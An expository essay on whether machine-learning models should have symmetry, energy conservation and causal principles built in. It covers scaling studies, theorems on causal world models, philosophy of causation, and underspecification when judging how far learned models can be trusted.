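Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulations of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted them at the next. If C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the lowest error that each could reach was about

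ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236.

The exponent gives the rate at which the error falls as computation grows. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary one's. Taken literally, the formulas imply that this advantage shrinks slightly, from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8. But the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap, so a constant advantage also fits the results. The largest experiments used about a millionth of the 10²⁵ operations that Brehmer and colleagues give for the largest language models of 2024.

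Augmenting the training data with rotated copies removed one of the equivariant network's two benefits. When the networks trained for thousands of passes over a small set of examples, the rotated copies made the ordinary transformer as accurate as the equivariant one. When every example was new, the copies made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead, so its design saves computation as well as data.

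In practice this saving may be small. According to the first formula, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. But two networks with the same number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time, and the equivariant design makes poorer use of current hardware. The ordinary transformer also had some physics built in, so the experiment compared more built-in physics with less. Both networks ignored the order in which the program listed the objects' surfaces, and both moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved accuracy substantially in early trials.

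Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of symmetric designs grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces that others had calculated from quantum mechanics. All four repeatedly update their representation of each atom using information from its neighbours. The table gives the exponents for computation, amount of data and number of parameters, defined as before. The last column is calculated from the first exponent.

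| Network | Built-in treatment of rotation | Exponent for computation | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters | Error removed by ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.142 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 28% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 44% |
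| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 60% |

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN by about 1.8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking when they measured training hours instead of operations, which partly answers the objection about hardware.

They also tried rotating each input molecule in five random ways during training and penalising wrong predictions for the rotated versions. The exponent for computation stayed the same, while each update took six times as much computation. They tested only one simple version of the penalty, but the result suggests that teaching a model a rule during training may not bring the benefits of building it into the model's design.

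The table doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, however. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, and most of the improvement comes from the differences among them. Moving from the unconstrained network to EGNN, which adds the simplest form of symmetry, raised the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. GemNet-OC and eSEN can also describe the arrangement of atoms in more detail. Allowing more detailed directional patterns within eSEN improved the exponent further, although every version was equally symmetric. The good scaling may therefore come from combining a rich description of geometry with respect for rotations.

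The two studies differ in several other ways that could explain their results. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on their task, so they used a type of unconstrained network that got worse as they added layers. Brehmer and colleagues used a strong transformer as their baseline. Their task also included collisions, and they suggest that their equivariant network handles free motion and gravity with few parameters but needs much more computation to detect contact. In their study the ordinary network had the higher exponent for parameters (0.909 compared with 0.348), the reverse of what Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found, so the answer probably depends on the task.

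Practitioners are also divided on whether to build in equivariance. Brehmer and colleagues note that a prominent protein-folding model of 2024 replaced it with data augmentation because the equivariant design brought no benefit. According to Creed and colleagues, equivariant networks hold most of the top places in current rankings for models of atomic forces, but their efficiency advantage often disappears in comparisons that control for the number of parameters.

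### Forces that create energy

A network can respect every rotation and still create energy from nothing. In physics, the force on an atom is the downhill slope of an energy E that depends on the atoms' positions:

F = −∇E.

If an atom moves around and returns to its starting point while the others stay still, the energy E is the same as before, so forces computed from the slope of E have added no energy overall. A network that predicts forces directly can add or remove energy over the same path, because its forces may not be the slope of any energy.

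Suppose such a network makes a small error and adds a force of (−0.1y, 0.1x) to an atom at position (x, y). At distance 1 from the centre, this force has size 0.1 and points along the circle. An atom that goes round the circle once anticlockwise travels 6.28 units and gains 0.63 units of energy, though it ends up where it started. The error turns with the molecule, so a test for rotations would not detect it. If the true forces are around 10, the error is only 1% of them and barely affects the average test score. But a simulation repeats the prediction over many steps, and the atom can gain energy on every lap.

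The remedy is to have the network predict E and to compute the forces from its slope, using the same kind of differentiation as gradient descent. The forces then conserve energy for every setting of the parameters, apart from errors from simulating time in finite steps. If rotating the system doesn't change the predicted energy, the forces rotate with the system. Computing the slope adds a calculation to every step of the simulation.

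Creed and colleagues warn that predicting forces directly can make simulations unstable and give inaccurate results for crystal vibrations. They recommend energy-based models where physical consistency matters most. But they also report that Orb-v3, a model with neither built-in symmetry nor energy conservation, can match equivariant networks on some properties that depend on the finer shape of the energy surface, with less computation. They leave open whether built-in physics will still help at extreme scale.

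Engineers can also combine the two approaches. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe a method that first trains a network to predict forces directly, which is faster, then removes that output and continues training with forces computed from the energy. Some of the projection methods described earlier also introduce the constraint late in training. The scaling study used only directly predicted forces, so it provides no evidence on whether energy conservation improves scaling.

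### From symmetry to causality

These experiments concern symmetry and the conservation of energy. None of them tested a causal principle, so any conclusion about causality is an inference from them.

Scale probably helps less with causality. Augmentation works for rotations because an engineer who knows the forces on one molecule also knows them for every rotated copy. But records of patients who took a drug don't show what would have happened to the other patients if they had taken it, so an engineer can't use them to produce the missing examples. An ordinary network also gets closer to the right rule for rotations as it trains on more molecules in different positions, but more records of the two coins don't help it choose between the two models.

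Building in causality calls for more care than building in symmetry, because the causal graph for a disease or a market is usually somebody's best guess, while the rotation rule for molecules is exact and known in advance. Even symmetry can do harm when a network applies it too strictly.

A user can also describe a structure to a large language model in words instead of building it in. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether this works for data such as tables, graphs and molecules. In one experiment from the review, researchers kept the graph, the question and the model the same and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A model that had recovered the graph itself would answer the same way each time. In another experiment, researchers removed the language model from three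 forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better.

Rezaee concludes that built-in structure has moved to other parts of these systems rather than disappeared. The review has a single author, and many of the experiments predate current models, which may be less sensitive to wording. But the first result applies directly to causal graphs, because a list of arrows means the same thing in any order.

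### Must a capable agent learn causes anyway?

If every sufficiently capable model has to learn what causes what, building in that knowledge might save some training but would not be essential. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem of this kind about what an agent (any system that makes decisions to get a high score) must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes.

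The theatre company shows how the proof works. Suppose a program guesses each night whether the leading man is ill and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. It receives no news of the actors or the food. It knows only that a virus from outside strikes him on a share q of nights and strikes the leading lady on the rest. Let p be the probability that he is ill when the virus strikes her. His overall probability of illness is then q + (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes from "well" to "ill" when this reaches one half, which happens at

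q = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p).

The right value of p is 0.17 because her virus is not evidence about the food, so the best program switches at a share of about 40%. A program that treats the virus as an ordinary illness uses 0.43 and switches at about 12%. So we can find out which value a program uses by changing q and watching its guesses, without looking inside it. We can use other mixtures to learn how the food affects him.

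Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost every environment that meets their conditions, someone could reconstruct the causal graph and all its probabilities from the agent's best decisions in this way. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects the score. In the example it includes the food and the leading man's illness, but the program could guess perfectly without knowing how bad food affects the leading lady. The conditions are demanding:

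- The agent decides well after every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and after every mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others.
- The agent's decision has no effect on the variables that determine its score. A guess about an illness meets this condition, but a treatment for the illness does not.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that some changes require a different decision.

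"Almost every" excludes finely balanced cases, such as an environment where a variable changes the score's spread but not its average. The best decision then stays the same, so we can't learn anything about that variable from it.

Someone can still reconstruct an approximate causal model from an imperfect agent if the agent's expected score always stays within a small amount of the best possible. The model's errors grow in proportion to that amount. In the example, a program that may fall short by 0.02 could switch anywhere between about 39% and 41%, which puts its value of p between 0.15 and 0.19. Such errors can hide weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good approximate causal model can find good decisions after any of these interventions, including for other goals that involve the same variables.

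The second condition excludes robots and most other agents that act on their surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work on that extension. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, proves a different result for an agent that sees the complete state of its environment and changes it by acting. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. If the agent achieves goals with many steps almost as reliably as any agent could, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probable results of each action. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the failures rarer. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a model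 of what its actions do.

The sequel requires skill at many goals in one unchanging environment, whereas the first theorem requires skill at one task under many changes. The sequel's conclusion is weaker in one respect, because a model of what each action leads to doesn't have to include how the variables within a state affect each other.

### Why the theorems don't settle the matter for present systems

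Both theorems have the form "if an agent is this capable, then it has such a model", so someone has to establish the capability separately for each system. No practical set of tests can cover every intervention and every mixture. A high average score isn't enough either, because the first theorem limits the shortfall after each change, and an agent can average well while failing badly after a few changes. Some current systems clearly fall short. The video generators in *What-If World* usually gave the wrong outcome when the researchers changed only the friction of a surface or the mass of an object.

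The theorems also don't imply that training will produce a sufficiently capable agent. Richens and Everitt note that training on many environments rewards learning a causal model but may not produce one, and that an agent can't learn the model if its data don't determine it. The theorem therefore implies that a system trained only on observations will usually fall short of that capability, because observations usually fit several causal models.

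Richens and Everitt assume that the environment has a causal graph with no loops, and they take from Reichenbach the idea that causal mechanisms explain how its variables are related. Because their first theorem starts from these principles, it cannot show that an agent meeting all the conditions discovered them for itself. In the theorem, "learning a causal model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions, and the network may not store it in any recognisable form.

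Some evidence suggests that training alone can produce such a model. Richens and Everitt cite a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Other researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. By contrast, the model of planetary orbits predicted well but showed no sign of having learned the law of gravity. The results may differ because a network can't predict legal moves in Othello without keeping track of the whole board.

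The first theorem applies both to agents that learn a causal model and to agents whose engineers build one in, so it doesn't show that building one in is unnecessary.

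## Is causality certain enough to be fixed in advance?

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the world has a causal graph without loops. An engineer who builds a causal principle into a model makes the same kind of assumption, and training can't correct it if it is false. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how certain such principles are, and some of the principles don't fit cases that physicists discovered in the twentieth century.

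### Hume, Kant and Russell

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume looked for an experience of a cause forcing its effect to happen, and found none. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the first ball roll, the contact, and the second ball roll away. We see "one event following another", but never a connection between them. After many similar collisions we come to expect the second ball to move, and Hume thought that our idea of necessity comes from this habit. A network that learns to predict the next frame of a video is in much the same position, since it receives only frames. Hume's argument gives no reason to doubt that the next ball will move, but it implies that our confidence comes from past cases and can't amount to certainty.

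Immanuel Kant agreed that we never observe necessity, but argued in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that without causality we would have no ordered experience to learn from. Someone looking over a house may see the roof and then the door, and someone watching a boat drift downstream sees it first higher up the river and then lower down. In both cases one perception follows another, but only the boat has changed. Kant argued that we can tell the difference because we take the order of the boat's positions to follow from a rule, whereas we could have looked at the house in the opposite order. He concluded that anyone who experiences events must already assume that every event has a cause.

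The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1966 that this argument wrongly moves from what we must perceive to what must happen. If the boat drifts downstream, we must see its positions in that order, but it doesn't follow that the boat had to drift downstream. Even if Kant is right, his conclusion has limits. In *Kantian and Neo-Kantian First Principles for Physical and Metaphysical Cognition*, Cuffaro (2019) reads him as describing the conditions under which we can know objects, not how things are apart from us. The conclusion also doesn't help an engineer decide whether a drug causes a symptom or the reverse.

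Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the principle altogether. In "On the Notion of Cause", a 1912 address that he reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He had looked up "cause" in a philosophical dictionary and found three definitions that contradicted each other. He also pointed out that advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy never use the word. They use equations, and these generally work in both directions of time. Suppose a ball is 15 metres up and rising at 10 metres per second. If we round the acceleration of gravity to 10, its height s seconds from now is

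15 + 10s − 5s².

With s = 1 this gives 20 metres, the height one second later, and with s = −1 it gives 0 metres, the height one second earlier. Nothing in the equation makes the earlier height the cause and the later one the effect.

### What an intervention changes

The modern defence of causes starts from what happens when someone intervenes. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, give the example of a rooster that crows at sunrise. Forcing it to crow early won't make the sun rise earlier, but moving it east, where the sun rises earlier, can make it crow earlier. The correlation between crowing and sunrise is the same in both directions, and only the interventions show which is the cause.

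The same test separates past from future in examples like Russell's. If someone hits the ball at 15 metres so that it rises at 16 metres per second, the equation becomes 15 + 16s − 5s². It correctly puts the ball at 26 metres one second after the hit. But it wrongly puts the ball at −6 metres, below the ground, one second before the hit, because the hit changed only the ball's later motion.

Russell could answer that an equation for the ball, the bat and the player together would again work in both directions, and that nobody can act on the universe from outside. According to the entry *causal eliminativism* in PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, he later became more accepting of causal terms in science. The entry also describes neo-Russellianism, a current view that causation is real but not part of fundamental physics. That is enough for a model of a patient or a market, because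 people do act on patients and markets from outside. But on this view causal principles are generalisations about such systems, so they can have exceptions.

### Kant's answer as a program

Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, treats Kant's account of experience as the design for a program. The program receives a sequence of sensor readings and has to make sense of it, which Evans takes to mean more than predicting the next reading. It must construct a theory with objects, a starting state and explicit rules that reproduces the readings. Evans (2020), in *Kant’s Cognitive Architecture*, requires each theory to meet four unity conditions:

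- Object connectedness: a chain of relations, such as "next to", links every object to every other.
- Conceptual unity: every attribute belongs to a set of alternatives that exclude each other, such as "on" and "off".
- Static unity: the description of each moment obeys all the theory's constraints and its rules about what holds at a single moment.
- Temporal unity: each moment follows from the one before by the theory's causal rules, and whatever the rules don't change stays as it was.

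Suppose successive readings of a lamp are on, on, off, on, on, off. No causal rule about "on" and "off" alone can produce this sequence, because "on" sometimes leads to "on" and sometimes to "off". The program can instead add a hidden attribute that cycles through three phases, and a rule that the lamp is on in phases 1 and 2 and off in phase 3. This theory predicts the next reading and can fill in a missing one.

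The program searches for theories with a general-purpose solver rather than gradient descent. It tries a series of templates, each of which limits the objects, attributes and rules that a theory may contain. For each template, it writes the readings and the unity conditions in a logical language called Answer Set Programming, and the solver looks for the simplest theory that satisfies them all. In a version for raw images, the solver also finds the parameters of a small neural network that turns pixels into symbols.

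Evans tested the program on cellular automata, drum rhythms, nursery tunes and number sequences from intelligence tests, and on tasks that involved combining light and touch sensors or tracking objects that disappear behind others. The program did significantly better than the neural networks he compared it with, but those networks date from 2020 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It matched human performance on the intelligence tests, although he had not designed it for them. It needed very little data, which Evans attributes to the strong inductive bias of the unity conditions. The problems were small, and Evans lists scaling among the program's limitations.

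The program can enforce universal causation, which a penalty on a video generator can't, because the solver can reject any theory that lacks an explicit rule for some change. But a theory that passes may still be false. For example, a theory could explain six coin tosses by inventing six hidden phases, one for each toss. The preference for simple theories makes such inventions less likely, but the requirement that every change have a cause encourages them. Evans leaves rules that involve chance for future work.

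### Events and correlations without ordinary causes

Chance may be part of nature. Two identical radioactive atoms can decay an hour apart, and standard quantum theory gives the probability of decay per minute but no reason why one decayed first. Many physicists took this as a refutation of Kant. Cuffaro argues that the physicist Niels Bohr responded in a more Kantian way, by treating causality as an idealisation that applies only within a limited domain. Interpretations of quantum theory still differ on whether the randomness is real or reflects our ignorance, so the evidence doesn't disprove universal causation, but it does make certainty about it hard to defend.

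The common-cause principle faces a more precise challenge. Suppose two distant laboratories each receive one particle from a pair prepared together. In each laboratory, a coin toss selects one of two measurements, and a lamp then shows red or green. Quantum theory predicts, and experiments confirm, that with suitable measurements the lamps differ about 85% of the time when both coins land heads and match about 85% of the time otherwise.

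Could the particles carry instructions from their common source? The instructions would have to fix a colour for each laboratory and each side of the coin, and a perfect set would need to satisfy

- left tails = right tails,
- left tails = right heads,
- left heads = right tails, and
- left heads ≠ right heads.

The three equations make all four colours the same, so the last condition fails. The four cases are equally likely and any set of instructions fails in at least one, so its average success rate can't exceed 75%. Choosing the instructions at random doesn't help, because the average success rate of several sets can't exceed that of the best one. The physicist John Bell proved the first limit of this kind in 1964.

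Wood and Spekkens examined three ways to keep a causal explanation. One laboratory might influence the other faster than light, a hidden cause might influence both the particles and the coins, or the choice of measurement might affect the particles' past. Each explanation must also account for why neither lamp alone reveals anything about the other laboratory's coin. Suppose the right-hand lamp is green exactly when the left coin matches a hidden coin. If the hidden coin is fair, the lamp is green half the time whichever side the left coin shows, so the influence is invisible. If the hidden coin lands heads 60% of the time, the lamp is green 60% of the time when the left coin shows heads and 40% when it shows tails. The left laboratory could then send messages faster than light by choosing which side its coin shows instead of tossing it.

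An explanation is fine-tuned if an independence in the data holds only because the parameters have special values, as here, when the hidden coin is exactly fair. If all parameter values are equally likely in advance, the special ones have a total probability of zero. Wood and Spekkens prove that every explanation of the three kinds needs fine-tuning, though their proof doesn't cover theories with causal loops. One must therefore give up either the principle that correlations have causes of this kind or the rule against fine-tuning.

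Fine-tuning isn't always absurd. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so the indoor and outdoor temperatures are uncorrelated even though the outdoor temperature affects the indoor one. Wood and Spekkens discuss a version of quantum theory in which a process of settling into equilibrium has a similar effect. In that version, signals faster than light would be possible wherever the equilibrium is imperfect.

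The problem can also mislead an engineer who takes a graph from a standard discovery program. Such programs infer the graph only from which variables are independent, and Wood and Spekkens show that for these experiments one of them infers a common cause in the particles' past. A neural causal model with that graph could never exceed 75%, regardless of its size or training time, while the data show 85%.

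Bell correlations don't matter for data such as hospital records, but the common-cause principle also has everyday exceptions. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice, which have both risen over the centuries for unrelated reasons. Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, object more generally to treating the rules that connect causal graphs with correlations as axioms. They found no paper on real data in which a causal graph passed all its tests of independence. Even a correct graph can be expected to fail some tests by chance. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, it fails at least one 64% of the time. But they also note that most real systems have unmeasured common causes, a problem that more data won't remove.

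### Feedback in monthly figures

Labeling each variable with its time usually removes an apparent causal loop, but only if the measurements are frequent enough. Suppose demand falls by half a unit the day after the price is one unit above normal, and the price rises by half a unit the day after demand is one unit above normal. Every arrow in the daily graph runs from one day to the next, so the graph has no loops.

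Now suppose the only records are monthly averages. If someone holds the price two units above normal for a 30-day month, demand is normal on the first day and one unit below normal on the other 29, so its average falls by 0.97. If someone instead holds demand two units above normal, the average price rises by 0.97. Each monthly average affects the other within the same month, so a correct monthly graph needs arrows in both directions. A program that forbids loops must omit one of these effects, even though every cause still comes before its effect in the daily process.

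A constraint based on a physical law that is exact from moment to moment can also fail over long intervals. Falasca and Zanna (2026), in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, studied a small model of the atmosphere in which some forces only move energy from one variable to another. Earlier methods impose this rule in continuous time, and models built that way became unstable when trained on every hundredth step of a simulation. Falasca and Zanna instead made the corresponding part of each step a rotation, which preserves energy over an interval of any length. Their model remained stable even when trained on every five-hundredth step.

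People create another kind of feedback when they react to a policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that households and firms change their habits when they expect government policy to change. If families save most of a rare tax refund, a model that treats this habit as a fixed mechanism will wrongly predict that they would also save most of a yearly refund. It is therefore safer to assume that a mechanism is stable when it links altitude to temperature than when it links refunds to saving.

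### The price of certainty

Bayes' rule has a simple form for comparing two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the violation is real / its probability if the rule holds).

Suppose the odds that a principle has exceptions are 1 to 1,000,000, and the evidence is 1,000,000,000 times as likely if it has exceptions as if it has none. The new odds are 1,000 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. Thirty independent observations, each twice as likely if the principle has exceptions, would provide that much evidence. If the initial probability of exceptions is zero, it remains zero after the same evidence.

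The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to avoid prior probabilities of zero. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

Allowing a small probability that a rule will be violated barely increases a model's loss when the rule holds. If the model gives a violation a probability of one in a million and none occurs, its loss is −log₂(0.999999), or about 0.0000014 bits. If the violation does occur, the loss is about 20 bits, whereas it would be infinite if the model had given the violation a probability of zero.

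Giving a claim a small prior probability still protects against bad evidence. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive from Switzerland about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The odds against such a result by chance were hundreds of millions to one, but an equipment fault could also explain it. If a fault had a prior probability of one in a thousand and faster-than-light travel one in a million, and both would produce the same reading, the fault would still be a thousand times more likely. The physicists later found such a fault, a loose fibre-optic cable.

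A hard constraint works like a prior of zero on every model that breaks the rule, because training can't reach those models. An engineer can still doubt the rule and change the program later, but must first notice that something is wrong, and the constrained model will never predict a violation.

### Broken symmetries and forbidden links

A law can hold exactly in nature and still fail in the recorded data. The laws that govern particle collisions are the same for an observer who has turned or is moving at a steady speed, which physicists call Lorentz symmetry. But a detector sits in one place and has gaps. If a collision is turned so that some particles fly down the beam pipe, the detector misses them and the record changes. In *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, Glowacki (2026) therefore considers strict symmetry too restrictive for realistic collider data and uses a penalty instead.

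Glowacki trained networks to tell two kinds of particle spray apart. The penalty was the squared difference between a network's answers for a spray and for a transformed copy of it. On familiar data the penalty made no real difference, as accuracy was 94.0% with it and 94.2% without it. On an unfamiliar but similar particle, the penalty raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.4%, although results with the penalty varied by about as much between training runs. On a very different particle, accuracy rose only from 52.6% to 54.1%, where guessing would give about 50%. The experiment did not include a network with exact symmetry, so the case against the hard constraint here is argued but untested.

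Falasca and Zanna give a similar example from a standard test system for turbulence, with 20 variables arranged in a ring. All the variables follow the same equation, but each is driven by an external force of a different strength, between 4 and about 31. A convolutional network that takes only the variables as input would apply the same rule to every variable, so it could not learn these differences.

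The same test system shows how a causal constraint can go wrong. Falasca and Zanna first estimated from undisturbed data how much a small push to one variable changes each of the others one step later. They treated responses close to zero as missing arrows and penalised the network for using them:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (slope of output k with respect to input j)²,

where the sum covers the pairs without an arrow. The system has 60 true links between different variables. The estimated graph missed two of them and added one that doesn't exist. An added link does little harm, because the network can still learn that its slope is zero. A missed link is worse, because the penalty pushes a real effect towards zero.

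To limit this damage, they capped the penalty for each pair by replacing the squared slope with

min(slope², γ).

Once the squared slope exceeds γ, the penalty stops growing, so it no longer shrinks the slope. They set γ near the low end of the squared responses they had accepted as real, so that the penalty still shrinks any slope smaller than a detectable effect.

Suppose the true slope is 0.5, the prediction error is (slope − 0.5)², λ is 10 and γ is 0.01. The ordinary penalty reduces the slope to 0.5/11, or about 0.045. With the cap, the total loss is lowest at the correct value of 0.5, but gradient descent reaches it only from a suitable starting point. A slope that starts at zero climbs to 0.045 and stops, because the penalty still grows with the slope below 0.1. Falasca and Zanna start the linear part of their network from an ordinary least-squares fit, which should reduce this risk.

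Despite the errors in the graph, their network with the capped penalty predicted the effect of a strong push slightly better for the average state, and clearly better for the variability, than a network with only the energy rule. They did not use the causal penalty for El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, because 792 months of records were too few to identify direct links among 20 variables. They kept the energy rule because it comes from theory rather than from those records.

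### What to fix, and where

Time order is the safest principle to build into a forecast, partly because it requires no assumption about how the world works. Someone forecasting on Monday won't have Tuesday's measurements, so leaving them out of the formula loses nothing. Whether other uses of the principles are safe depends on the data and the system.

| Rule | Safest to fix | Risky to fix |
|---|---|---|
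| Causes come before effects | Forecasts, and records with reliable dates for the events | Records dated by when someone entered them |
| Influence has a limited speed | Physical models on a grid, with a limit above the fastest real signal | Long steps in which influence can cross many cells |
| No causal loops | Variables measured more often than they can react to each other | Monthly or yearly averages of things that react within days |
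| Correlations have causes | Nowhere as a hard rule, though useful as a guide | Shared trends, selected samples, quantum experiments |
| Mechanisms stay the same | Physical processes under known conditions | People who learn about the change |
| Every event has a cause | Explicit theories of systems without chance | Random or partly observed systems |

The rule that no signal travels faster than light is almost as certain as the rule that causes precede effects, since no experiment has confirmed an exception. Even Bell correlations can't carry a message faster than light. The speed limit also means engineers don't have to guess the causal graph. Falasca and Zanna note that on a physical grid, where each place affects only its neighbours, locality determines which links are permitted.

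A particular causal graph deserves less confidence than any of these rules, unless someone designed the system or has intervened on it. A graph of an electronic circuit can be a hard constraint. A graph estimated from patients' records is better used as a capped penalty, which strong evidence for an arrow missing from the graph can outweigh.

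## When can the conclusions of a learned model be trusted?

A model with a sound causal principle built in can still reach a false conclusion, and a model that learned everything from data can reach a true one. A simple argument says that we should nevertheless distrust what learned models conclude about unfamiliar cases:

1. A conclusion is no more reliable than the principles used to reach it.
2. A model trained by gradient descent learns its principles from data, and a learned principle may fail in unfamiliar cases.
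3. Therefore the model's conclusions about unfamiliar cases are unsupported.

### Testing the argument for distrust

A conclusion does not depend entirely on the principles behind it if other evidence supports it. We can often check a conclusion without knowing how the model reached it. For example, if a model claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97, we can confirm this with a calculator even if the model guessed.

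The tests on videos and planetary orbits leave little doubt that learned principles can fail. But a case can differ from the training data in ways that don't matter. The parity network's design, for example, made the length of its input irrelevant. Most trained models have no such guarantee, and we can rarely tell from their training data which differences matter.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong, because a principle that may fail can still support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich stress in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) that no learner can do without assumptions. By the same argument, then, no conclusion that goes beyond the data could be trusted, whoever draws it.

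Like a model's conclusions, a doctor's judgement about the cause of a fever is learned from training and experience, and is sometimes wrong. For centuries doctors bled feverish patients, confident that it helped. We trust doctors today because of their record with similar patients, and because colleagues, laboratory tests and clinical trials can catch their mistakes.

This reply supports trusting learned models only if they have a comparable record and comparable checks. A person who can do one task well can usually do closely related ones, so even a short record is good evidence of their ability. Models' abilities are less even. The video generator Seedance scored almost perfectly on floating ice but zero for physics when the ice contained a stone. A second copy of a model also has the same faults as the first, so it is a weaker check than a second doctor, who may notice what the first doctor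 missed.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A good test score is a poor substitute for such a record, because models with equal scores can behave very differently in new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this problem widely known. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data. Incidental choices, such as the random numbers that training starts from, then determine which model it returns.

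Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × (I/N) × S − I/D,

where N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the rate of transmission, and D is the average number of days that someone stays infectious. At the start almost everyone can catch it, so S is close to N and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine only this difference.

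Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. The values β = 0.3 and D = 5 fit, since 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. So do β = 0.15 and D = 20, since 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is about 6% for the first pair and 30% for the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting value of D decided which forecast gradient descent produced. The data came from exactly these equations, so the model's form was not to blame.

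Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which typically means a gap of about ten points between the best and worst copies. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of photographs that showed objects in unusual settings.

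Ten models for detecting eye disease were trained with different seeds. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The seed also affected how closely the language model BERT followed gender stereotypes when judging sentences. Across seeds, the correlation between its judgements and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

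These models are old, and newer ones may vary less, but scale didn't remove the problem at the time. A larger classifier trained on far more images varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs but more on low-contrast ones.

In the theatre example, the best predictor for ordinary nights gives 0.43 for the leading man's illness, so every well-trained model makes the same mistake on the night of the virus. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, some of the models with the best score may also be right in the new conditions. If so, an engineer can find one by testing several models under those conditions, without losing accuracy on ordinary cases.

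### What a guarantee by construction covers

A hard constraint rules out one class of errors for every input and every setting of the parameters. Tests cannot guarantee this, because they cover only the inputs someone tried. The constraint does not prevent other kinds of errors.

The epidemic equations already contain two hard constraints. Everyone who leaves one group (susceptible, infected or recovered) enters another, so the groups always add up to the whole population. The equations also calculate tomorrow's numbers only from today's, so no influence runs backwards in time. Both constraints hold for every β and D, so the forecasts of 6% and 30% both satisfy them, even though at least one forecast is wrong. A constraint helps to choose between models only if some of them break it. A fact about the disease, such as that patients are infectious for about five days, would help here, and epidemiologists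 get such facts from other data.

Enforcing a constraint can also turn a wrong answer into one that satisfies the constraint but is still wrong. In the theatre example, the projection changed the probabilities from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). If the company has already decided to cancel, the corrected probabilities are still badly wrong. They also look more trustworthy than the original ones, which were visibly inconsistent because they summed to 1.2.

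The principle may also be wrong, as when a causal graph omits a real link. Grosso and colleagues point out that a network with an exact built-in symmetry can't detect new physics that violates that symmetry.

### A record of success on similar cases

A self-driving car has to cover about three million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once per million miles on average. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if a car covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of producing this record.

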